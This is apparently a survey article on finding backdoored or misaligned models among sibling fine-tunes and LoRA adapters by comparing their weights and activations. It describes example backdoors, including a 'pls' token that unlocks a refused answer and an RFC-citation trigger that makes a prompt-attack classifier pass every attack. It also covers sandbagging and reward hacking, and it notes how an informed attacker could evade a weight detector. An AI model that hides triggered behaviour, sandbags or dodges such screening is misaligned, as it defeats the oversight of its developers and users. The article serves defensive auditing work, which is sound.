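# Finding the backdoored or misaligned model in a group of similar models by comparing their internals

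## What it means to look for the odd model out

Screening a group of related AI models means comparing their internals to find one that somebody has tampered with, or one that training has left with aims its developers did not want. Screeners must examine the internals because these faults may never show in ordinary use. Security researchers have worked on the problem since at least 2019, mostly calling it backdoor detection or trojan detection, and people who audit models for hidden aims now use many of the same methods.

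Suppose a company holds 200 versions of one openly available language model. One version drafts contracts, another answers customers, and another writes database code. Staff trained some of them in-house and downloaded the rest from a public hub. The company then learns that one of the 200 may carry hidden behaviour that an outsider planted. Nobody knows which version it is, what the behaviour is, or what triggers it. Staff could chat with the models for months without typing the words that set it off. But the company has all 200 files, so it can also examine the models' internals.

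### The models and what can be wrong with them

The openly available model is the *base model*, from which the others come. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of further training on specialised examples that turns the base model into a contract drafter or a coder. It shifts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. Models with a common base are *siblings*, and the 200 together are the *model population*. Models trained with the same recipe but different random starting values also count as siblings, though their weights differ much more.

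*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) calls *LoRA adapters* the dominant format for distributing fine-tunes. An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores only the difference. For a weight matrix W, the adapter holds two thin matrices, B and A, and the fine-tuned model replaces W with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. Adapters are therefore inexpensive to make and share, and a company can easily end up with 200 of them.

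A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with every prompt. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept or behaviour. For example, activations might move along one direction whenever a text concerns contracts. Tools such as the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several models, let an investigator compare models by their features, which are easier to interpret than raw weights or activations.

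A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular *trigger* appears in its input. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models, some with a trigger as simple as the token "pls". One such model refuses to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but explains it when "pls" is added to the end of the question. Other models have no trigger word and instead turn negative whenever the conversation touches on one particular famous person.

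A *misaligned model* pursues or displays aims its developers did not want, with or without a trigger, and whether or not anyone planted those aims. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) group backdoors with sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on evaluations), reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and censorship of particular topics. They say all these behaviours lie dormant on ordinary inputs, and the auditor does not know what to look for.

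Comparing two models' internals, which researchers call *model diffing*, can reveal that something has changed before anyone finds the context that brings it out. The alternative, as *Diff Mining* (2026) describes it, is to search for specific contexts, possibly rare and unanticipated, in which a fine-tuned model might newly misbehave.

Shared models can also contain ordinary malware, which is a separate problem from the backdoors discussed here. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. In the main campaign, the attacker had appended a Windows remote-access program to the model file, where a file scanner can find it. A backdoor in the weights leaves the file format intact, so five is not an estimate of how many backdoored models are on Hugging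 Face.

### Giving every model a score

Call the models M1, M2 and so on up to MN, with N = 200 in the company's case. A few of them are bad; perhaps one, perhaps none. The task is to find a rule that gives each model Mi a number si, with no description of the fault to go on, so that bad models get higher numbers than clean ones. An investigator then works down the list from the top. The score need not explain anything. It only has to spare the investigator from studying 200 models with equal care. (It also cannot show by rank alone that a bad model exists, since a list of 200 clean models has a top as well.)

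Published detectors differ a good deal in what other information they use to pick out the odd model, and people often quote results for one version of the task as if they held for another.

In *outlier detection*, the rule uses only the population of models, without labels, and the score si measures how far Mi lies from the others. The largest body of such work comes from federated learning, in which many participants each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send the results to a central server for merging. Each round, the server receives a new set of similar models, some of which may be malicious. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) selects the five layers on which the participants' updates disagree most, measures the angle between each pair of updates on those layers, groups similar updates together and provisionally trusts the largest group. This method relies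 on an honest-majority assumption, meaning that fewer than half the participants are malicious. The company with 200 models can probably assume the same about its models.

*Learned classification* starts from models already labelled as clean or faulty. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) took 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models, reduced each adapter to 20 statistics of its weight change, and fitted a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. For each base model, the classifier made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters that were not used to fit it. However, the new poisoned adapters carried the same two kinds of trigger as the old ones, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021),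 which deals with poisoned training examples rather than poisoned models, warns that a detector trained on labelled anomalies may reliably find only similar ones. The company has no labelled examples of its fault and does not know whether anyone else's examples resemble that fault.

Some detectors are trained only on models known to be benign. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) fits a boundary around such models and treats any model outside it as suspicious. This approach doesn't require predicting the fault, but the training models must be varied enough to cover the range of benign models.

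*Reference comparison* measures how far a single *suspect model* is from a *reference model* that the investigator assumes to be clean. The reference is often the base model, as in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026). Hughes and colleagues object that, in practice, an auditor often cannot count on having an unpoisoned reference. Their objection is strongest when the base model also comes from an unknown source. A company that fine-tuned a well-known open model at least has access to the base, though whether to trust it is a separate question.

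Outlier detection, learned classification and reference comparison judge whole models, whereas a related approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, judges individual inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts with a single trained model and a trusted set of samples on which it behaves normally. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from the same internal mechanisms as on the trusted samples. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, 2026) addresses this problem for adapters. It finds that about five per cent of the places where an adapter attaches to the model respond little to clean inputs but spike when a trigger is present, and it rejects the inputs that cause these spikes. This protects a company running an adapter that may be backdoored, but it cannot pick out the backdoored adapter from a group of 200, because the spikes appear only when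 someone enters the trigger.

This distinction is not always clear. Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model with a reference, as a method for judging the whole model might, but their method ranks prompts by how strongly the two models disagree on them. An investigator would more naturally use that ranking to examine a model already under suspicion than to choose a suspect from 200 models.

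### Different is not the same as harmful

If only one model in a group has a fault, that model must differ from the others, at least in its weights. But a model can also differ without being faulty. A model that drafts contracts differs from one that writes database code because someone wanted them to do different jobs.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, show how badly this can mislead an outlier detector. They divided a standard set of small labelled images very unevenly among 100 participants in federated learning, drew ten at random for each round, and made one participant malicious. The malicious participant's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones and pointed in an unremarkable direction. The honest participants with the largest and most variable updates were the most likely to be wrongly flagged. The size and direction of an update are crude measures, and image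 classifiers are very different from language models, so a subtler score might do better. In the same kind of setting, Abacha and colleagues report wrongly flagging fewer than 10 per cent of honest participants, against 31 to 32 per cent for the nearest method of comparable effectiveness. Even at that lower rate, a group with 199 clean models could produce nearly 20 false alarms to investigate.

Switching to a reference model does not remove the difficulty, because harmless fine-tuning also makes a model differ from its base. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a comparison with the base alone cannot show whether a method detects the backdoor or only the fine-tuning. To separate the two, they trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks words by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to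 respond to them. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had found a word the model had learned to recognize, whether or not that word triggered bad behavior.

The opposite error is a fault that every sibling has. Suppose, as a simplification, that each model's weights are the sum of the base weights W0, a shared fault F and the change Ti that its own task required. The difference between two siblings is then

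(W0 + F + Ti) − (W0 + F + Tj) = Ti − Tj,

and F has dropped out. If the company mixed the same poisoned examples into all 200 training sets, no comparison among the 200 would reveal it, though a comparison with the base would, since that leaves F + Ti. If the fault was in the base from the start, both comparisons miss it. The case is not far-fetched. Haselhorst and colleagues include the publicly released models Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B among their suspects, to test them for censorship of sensitive political topics, and a habit like that in a base model could easily pass to all its descendants. An honest majority is no help here, because there isn't one.

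Even people who build the models themselves can be unsure which ones count as harmful. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans, struggled with this for years. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that a network that consistently gets one category wrong may have a trojan or may just have been poorly trained, and that false alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from honest data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Nobody planted them, but an attacker can potentially exploit them much like a planted trigger. Flagging such a model is therefore a mistake if the detector is meant to find sabotage, though arguably not if it is meant to find dangerous models.

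In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of investigators received five models, two sandbagging and three benign, along with a trusted reference. A benign model could not score more than five percentage points below the model it came from on any evaluation in the game. The organisers excluded visibly degraded models from the benign group because nobody had a reliable way to verify that a weaker model had lost an ability and was not hiding it. A referee checked the remaining models for other signs of bad faith. A company screening its own 200 models does not start with a group filtered this way, so some of its clean models will be worse than the others.

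### Hits, false alarms and rankings

Researchers test a detector on models they know to be bad or clean. For example, a test might include 20 bad models and 100 clean ones, and the detector would flag every model that scores above a threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean models | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of bad models that the detector flags: 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean models that it flags: 5 out of 100, or 5 per cent. Lowering the threshold can only push both rates up or leave them where they are, so either figure means little without the other. (Precision, the share of flagged models that are in fact bad, depends as well on how rare bad models are.)

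The *AUC* is the chance that the detector scores a random bad model above a random clean one, so it doesn't require a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The test above contains 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of one bad and one clean model. If the bad model scores higher in 1,880 of them, the AUC is 0.94. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

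TrojAI first graded each detector on the probability it assigned to each model, using a formula that punishes confident mistakes very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were often right about which models had trojans but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent considerable effort adjusting those probabilities to protect their scores. TrojAI later switched to the AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

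How to interpret an AUC still depends on what the detector was ranking. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also reports AUC, but there it measures how well a detector separates anomalous inputs from regular ones within a single model, not how well it picks one model from many. The share of bad models in the test matters too. About half of TrojAI's 19,264 models contained trojans, while the company expects one in 200 at most. With a single bad model, the AUC is the share of clean models that rank below it. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can be expected to rank about ten of the company's 199 clean models above the bad one.

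## Choosing the siblings, the reference model and the test inputs

A score can show that a model is unusual only if the screener knows how much harmless models differ from one another. The company with 200 models therefore has to decide which models to compare, what to measure them against, and which prompts to run before it scores any of them.

### Which models belong in a group

The 200 models do different jobs, so the company should group them by job, with contract drafters in one group and coders in another. The models in a group should also share a training recipe, because longer or more aggressive training usually moves the weights further.

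The size of a LoRA adapter, called its rank and equal to the number of columns in B, also matters. Lelle used rank-16 adapters to set a threshold on a weight statistic so that no clean adapter would be flagged. At rank 8 this threshold caught none of the poisoned adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged every clean one. Setting a separate threshold for each rank solved the problem, and an adapter's configuration file gives its rank.

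A less obvious condition is that the models should share a number format. Many models on public hubs are *quantized*, meaning their weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared models by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its base. By this measure, rounding changed Mistral more than fine-tuning changed Llama 2, so a single quantized model could look like the outlier in an otherwise clean group.

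Sorting 200 models by task, recipe, rank and format may leave the company with groups of five or ten, too few to estimate normal variation well. If the company knows a group's recipe, it can train a few more clean models to add to that group.

### Checking the claimed ancestry

For a model from a public hub, the company usually has at most the uploader's claim about what the base was. More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to a count that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Their tool checks ancestry from a sample of the weights, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It chooses the sampling positions based on each matrix's role and layer, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. In a test on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, the tool ranked the true parent first every time. It reported no false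 matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

Cosine similarity works well for ordinary fine-tunes, which typically score 0.99 or more against one another, but less well after heavier changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops for some extensively fine-tuned models and an almost complete loss of similarity after pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller). Someone can also rewrite a model's weights to hide its origin without changing what it computes. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a weights-only score that such rewriting left unchanged. The score perfectly separated descendants from independently trained models in tests on small networks and GPT-2.

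A false claim about a model's parent is harder to catch when the model and the claimed parent belong to the same family. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.977 for rejecting false claims of descent within the Llama 3 family.

If the company can query a model but does not have its file, it can compare the model's answers with those of its supposed parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give both models the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next word. They check whether the suspect agrees significantly more often with the supposed parent than with unrelated control models. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parents.

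None of these tests shows that a model is clean, because a backdoored fine-tune of Llama 2 still descends from Llama 2. Tests based on weights also miss *distillation*, in which a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student may acquire the teacher's behaviors, but it shares none of its weights. Merged models, which blend the weights of several others, also need care because they can inherit a fault from a parent the company has never seen. Bin Adil and Aamir can often estimate the proportions of the blend if they have the right list of candidate parents. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

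### Putting hidden units in the same order

Weight comparisons assume that the number in a given row and column has the same function in both models, which is generally not true of models trained from scratch with different random starting values.

Part of every transformer layer is a feed-forward network, which computes

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ is a simple function applied to each number separately. Each row of W₁, with the matching column of W₂, belongs to one *hidden unit*. Suppose unit 1 responds to dates and unit 2 to names, and someone swaps the two rows of W₁, the two entries of b₁ and the two columns of W₂. The output is exactly the same, but a row-by-row comparison would find two changed units. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write the general rule with a permutation matrix P, which reorders rows:

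W₁′ = PW₁,  b₁′ = Pb₁,  W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ.

Because of *permutation symmetry*, a layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000! equivalent orderings, and training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them.

Before comparing such models, the screener has to align them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, introduced three algorithms that reorder one model's units to match a reference model. A common approach is to compute how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Transformers make this harder, because their attention heads can also come in any order, and in many designs the activations passed between layers can be rotated if the weights rotate to match. Theus and colleagues allowed for these symmetries too, and could then blend independently trained GPT-2 models with little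 or no loss of performance. Still, *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that language models seem harder to align than vision models, so some of the distance left after alignment may simply be bad alignment. (A cruder remedy is to sort each matrix's weights by size, which Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found helpful for models trained from scratch and slightly harmful for fine-tunes.)

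Fine-tunes of one base mostly avoid the problem because they start with their units in the same order, and further training adjusts the units without shuffling them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to test whether two models share ancestry. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models the pairing is random. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models. One of the related models, Llemma, was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

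An attacker could defeat the simple version of the test by shuffling the units of a fine-tune. Zhu and colleagues therefore have a second version, which pairs the units twice, each time using a different set of activations, and checks that the two pairings agree. Any reordering should change both sets in the same way. A shuffled fine-tune is in itself some reason for suspicion, since ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle units.

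### How much harmless training runs differ

The best evidence on normal variation comes from researchers who trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random *seed*, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, using different random seeds. They then tested how well systems built on each copy worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6 per cent give or take 1.2 points. The same test measured gender bias, as the correlation between a system's treatment of various occupations and the real share of women in them. That correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, though nobody had trained for the bias. An unwanted habit in one sibling is therefore weak evidence that anyone put it there.

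Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning each model five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case reported, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

Models that share a base differ less. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned their models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models from the same copy of BERT gave the same answer 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for models from different copies. On examples designed to defeat common shortcuts, agreement fell to 88.3 and 81.9 per cent.

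A training run can go wrong without anyone tampering with it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Two of the largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in training error and poor final accuracy. Their weight statistics had begun to differ from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell. A detector that examined internals could correctly flag these two models as unusual, but nobody had tampered with them. At the same rate of 4 per cent, eight of the company's 200 models would be outliers. The rate may well not carry over, since fine-tuning is shorter and usually more stable than training from scratch.

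LoRA adapters can have very different weights but behave similarly. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 adapters, trained to predict brain activity, that differed only in their seeds. The cosine similarity between two adapters' weight changes averaged 0.026, so the changes were almost at right angles, but the resulting changes in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The weight changes differ because training starts from a random matrix A and changes it little, so the product BA stays in the set of directions determined by the initial A.

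This is compatible with the similarities of 0.99 that Bin Adil and Aamir found between fine-tunes. They compared whole models, most of whose weights come from the shared base, whereas the 0.026 figure compares only the changes. Comparing whole weights helps establish ancestry. A fault would be in the changes, but the changes in two clean adapters can look unrelated if their seeds differ.

### What to measure from

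The most direct comparison is with a trusted reference, such as a contract drafter that the company trained itself on data it had checked. But any single model has quirks from its seed, and if the reference is unusual, every suspect will look strange next to it. Sellam and colleagues advise caution in comparisons with a single baseline, since you can't tell from one run how much that baseline would vary. It is better to train five references with different seeds, which is often practical with adapters.

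The reference model also has to be trained for the same task as the suspects and be free of the fault. A reference trained for another task makes every contract-drafting model look odd, and one with the same hidden fault makes the faulty models look normal. Nikolić and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the control models in their ancestry test. If the controls come from a different field, ordinary resemblance between two code generators can be mistaken for descent, and if the controls come from the suspected parent, they hide a real relationship.

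The base model is easier to obtain, but a contract-drafting model trained twice as long may differ more from it than one with a small backdoor. Comparing models with the base also cannot reveal a fault they inherited from it.

A third possible reference is the group's median. The screener can take the median of each weight across the siblings, or the median of their distances from the base. Measuring from the median cancels out the siblings' shared skill at drafting contracts, but also any fault they share, so it seems sensible to measure from the base as well when it is available.

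### Scores that one extreme model cannot distort

Suppose five siblings lie at distances of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.40 from the base. The last one is much farther away than the others, and a good score should make it stand out.

The usual choice is the *z-score*, the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean. Here the mean is 0.172 and the standard deviation is 0.128, so the last model scores

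(0.40 − 0.172) / 0.128 ≈ 1.8.

That would not reach a typical threshold of 2 or 3, and no score in a group of five could, because the largest possible z-score in a group of n is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.79 when n is 5. If the last model were at 40 instead of 0.40, its score would still be 1.79, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

The median and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD) avoid this. The median distance is 0.12. The five models differ from it by 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.28, and the median of those differences, the MAD, is 0.01. Multiplying by 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The last model then scores

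(0.40 − 0.12) / (1.4826 × 0.01) ≈ 19.

Now suppose that more of the siblings have the fault. The table shows the faulty models in bold.

| Distances from the base | z-scores of the faulty models | Median-based scores of the faulty models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, **0.40** | 1.8 | 19 |
| 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, **0.40**, **0.41** | 1.1, 1.1 | 9.4, 9.8 |
| 0.10, 0.11, **0.40**, **0.41**, **0.42** | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 |

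With two faulty models, each makes the other's z-score less extreme, an effect that statisticians call *masking*. The median-based score still catches both. With three, the median comes from a faulty model, and the two clean siblings are the outliers, each about 10 units below it. A rule that flags only unusually large distances would then flag none of the models. If it flagged unusually small distances too, it would wrongly flag the two clean siblings, but that would at least alert an investigator that the group had split.

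Masking also occurs in large groups. If a share p of the models have the same fault and all lie at the same point, away from the rest, which sit together, each faulty model's z-score is √((1 − p)/p), however far away it is. The z-score is 3 if 10 per cent of the models are faulty and 2 if 20 per cent are. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean on any of four tasks. If two of the ten runs in a group did equally badly on a task, neither could be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would miss both on that task.

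The median-based score can also exaggerate trivial differences. Five siblings at 0.120, 0.120, 0.121, 0.121 and 0.130 have a MAD of 0.001, so the last one scores about 6. In the original group, a model at 0.13 scored less than 1. If more than half the siblings are exact copies, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. A score of 19 from five models is a good reason to investigate, but it is not a probability.

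### Choosing the prompts and the layer

To compare activations, the screener also has to choose prompts, and all siblings should get the same ones in the same format. A sample of ordinary work may never trigger a backdoor, although it is the obvious choice.

Lelle trained adapters to label user prompts as either harmless or an attempt to hijack an AI system. Adding 25 poisoned examples taught one adapter to label any prompt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. On ordinary test prompts, this adapter was right 95.7 per cent of the time, exactly the same as an adapter trained without poisoned examples. It labelled every attack harmless when the prompt began with the citation.

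A screener can add unusual phrases to the prompts, but it is hard to know which ones to try. Lelle's backdoor also worked with citations of other RFC documents, 96 per cent of the time on average, but with similar citations of other standards it worked only 17 per cent of the time. In a small Llama model, the same poisoning produced a backdoor that responded to almost any opening phrase beginning with "per". Lelle's detector tried a set of such phrases on each adapter. Its AUC was 1.0 when the set included some close to the trigger and about 0.92 when it did not. With a different trigger, made of common English words, one of the detector's two statistics failed completely.

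Using more prompts helps less than one might hope. If a trigger appears in a fraction q of ordinary prompts, the chance that a sample of n prompts contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million trigger and 10,000 prompts, that is about 1 per cent. Even if the trigger does turn up, averaging over all 10,000 prompts would make its effect 10,000 times smaller. The screener should therefore keep the largest differences between models as well as the average. (Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched finetuning instead aims to find the revealing prompts.)

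Clean models also disagree most on unusual prompts. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word predictions of differently seeded models and found that the models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Sellam and colleagues' results on their shortcut-defeating examples are consistent with this. So the inputs most likely to set off a rare-word trigger are also the most likely to produce false alarms. Scoring each kind of prompt separately partly addresses this, because a suspect's behaviour on rare phrases is then compared with its siblings' on the same phrases.

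Choosing a layer involves a similar compromise. In Lelle's adapters the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers. Overwriting the activations of one part of those networks cut the response to the trigger from 0.733 to 0.033. Harmless differences between seeds also vary with depth. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, adapters trained from different seeds agreed at only 0.151 in how they changed a single component's output, but at between 0.74 and 0.82 by the final layer. Both results support comparing later layers rather than individual components early in the network, but they come from two kinds of adapter, and a different fault could be elsewhere. Screeners can cover several layers if they score each against the siblings' spread at that layer. Otherwise the layers with the largest activations will dominate the total.

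## Screening models by their weight differences

A screener who has the model files can compare the models' weights without running them, which avoids the problem of choosing prompts. Subtracting the base model's weights from each sibling's leaves only what fine-tuning changed, and a backdoor added by fine-tuning must be somewhere in that change. Lelle computes a score from an adapter's weight changes in under a second on an ordinary processor, so a company could score 200 adapters in a few minutes. Published results for such scores range from perfect separation of bad and clean models to no better than guessing.

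### From a weight difference to five numbers

For a single weight matrix, the *weight difference* is

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base.

A LoRA adapter stores this difference directly, as the product BA. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model, subtracting the base weights recovers the difference, apart from rounding. Obidov points out that merging can dilute the signs of a backdoor, so the subtraction is worth doing.

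One difference matrix may hold 16.8 million numbers. *Singular value decomposition* breaks it into simpler pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each v is a direction in the activations entering the matrix, each u is a direction in the output, and the *singular value* σ measures how strongly the two are connected. If the input is v₁, fine-tuning adds σ₁u₁ to the output. σ₁ is the largest by convention. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such pieces for each matrix.

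For example, a 2×2 matrix could be changed by C, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), or by D, with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). C has singular values 4 and 3 because it scales each of the two inputs separately, by 3 and 4. D has only one non-zero singular value, 5. It maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to (5, 0) and the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 0). D therefore resembles a very simple backdoor, which has one fixed response to one pattern and no effect otherwise.

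Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues summarise each matrix with five statistics, shown here for C and D. In the formulas, πⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values, x is an entry of the matrix, and m is the mean of the entries.

| Statistic | Formula | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 5 |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | 5 | 5 |
| Energy share | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | 0.57 | 1 |
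| Spectral entropy | −(π₁ ln π₁ + … + πᵣ ln πᵣ) | 0.68 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | mean of (x − m)⁴ / (variance of x)² | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the change. Energy share and spectral entropy measure how far one direction dominates. When a single direction accounts for the whole change, the share is 1 and the entropy is 0. Kurtosis is about 3 when the entries follow a bell curve, and higher when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For example, a four-by-four matrix with a single non-zero entry has a kurtosis of about 14. C and D contain the same four numbers in different places, so they have the same norm and kurtosis and differ only in the other three statistics.

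An adapter's singular values can be computed without forming the full matrix BA. A standard factorisation writes B as Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ as Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ then has the same non-zero singular values as BA. For a rank-16 adapter, R₁R₂ᵀ has 256 entries, while BA has 16.8 million. Of the five statistics, only kurtosis requires every entry of BA.

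### A classifier built on the five statistics

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to look more like D than C. Their poisoned adapters follow a simple rule, such as producing "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears, and a rule like that might dominate the weight change. They computed the five statistics for four attention matrices in the model's 21st layer (query, key, value and output), which gives 20 numbers per adapter.

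For each base model, the calibration set had 400 clean adapters, 50 trained on each of eight public datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, coding and classification. It also had 100 poisoned adapters, half with the trigger "cf" and half with "Important update:". The attackers' examples made up 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the poisoned adapters' training data. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. They used a fifth of the calibration adapters to choose the threshold. If every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, they set the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score.

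The detector scored perfectly on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, each tested with 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent. The two triggers were not new to the detector, and neither were the tasks, because the clean test adapters came from four of the same eight datasets.

No single statistic did as well as the combination. Averaged over the four matrices, the largest singular value had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the base model, and the Frobenius norm had 0.57 to 0.61. Energy share and entropy had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.83. Kurtosis had an AUC of 0.98 on Llama but 0.79 on Gemma.

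Even these figures assume some knowledge of the labels. The direction of a difference can flip from one base model to another, so the researchers counted an AUC of 0.2 as 0.8. A classifier can learn from labelled examples which direction is suspicious, but a company without them would have to investigate adapters with either unusually high or unusually low kurtosis.

In Llama, the researchers could sometimes read the backdoor from the weights. They listed the words that the strongest output direction of one matrix makes most likely, and looked for variants of "HACK". The highest variant ranked about fifth on average at 5 per cent poisoning and about tenth at 3 per cent. At 1 per cent, the top 20 usually contained no variant, although the classifier still detected those adapters.

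The two groups separated much better at some layers than at others, with a combined index of separation of 0.79 at layer 21 and only 0.07 at layer 9. Adapters for the same base model had fairly similar statistics, with an average cosine similarity of 0.32, compared with −0.15 for adapters of different bases. Every new base therefore needs its own calibration set. The researchers assume the attacker does not know about the detector, because one who did could train the adapter to spread the malicious change over more directions.

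As built, this detector needs labelled bad models. Computing the 20 numbers does not require labels, so a screener without any could compare each adapter's numbers with the median of its siblings. But the perfect scores came from the labelled version, and the study does not show how well the unlabelled one would work.

### When the seed matters more than the poison

Lelle found a different signal in how unevenly fine-tuning changed an adapter's 196 matrices. To compute the score, Lelle takes the Frobenius norm of BA for each matrix and divides it by the square root of the number of entries, so that matrices of different sizes are comparable. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 results.

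The adapters were the prompt classifiers with the RFC trigger. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and 30 poisoned ones scored between 1.062 and 1.119, giving an AUC of 1.000. The score also detected all six poisoned adapters that Lelle's behavioural detector missed when its test phrases contained nothing close to the trigger.

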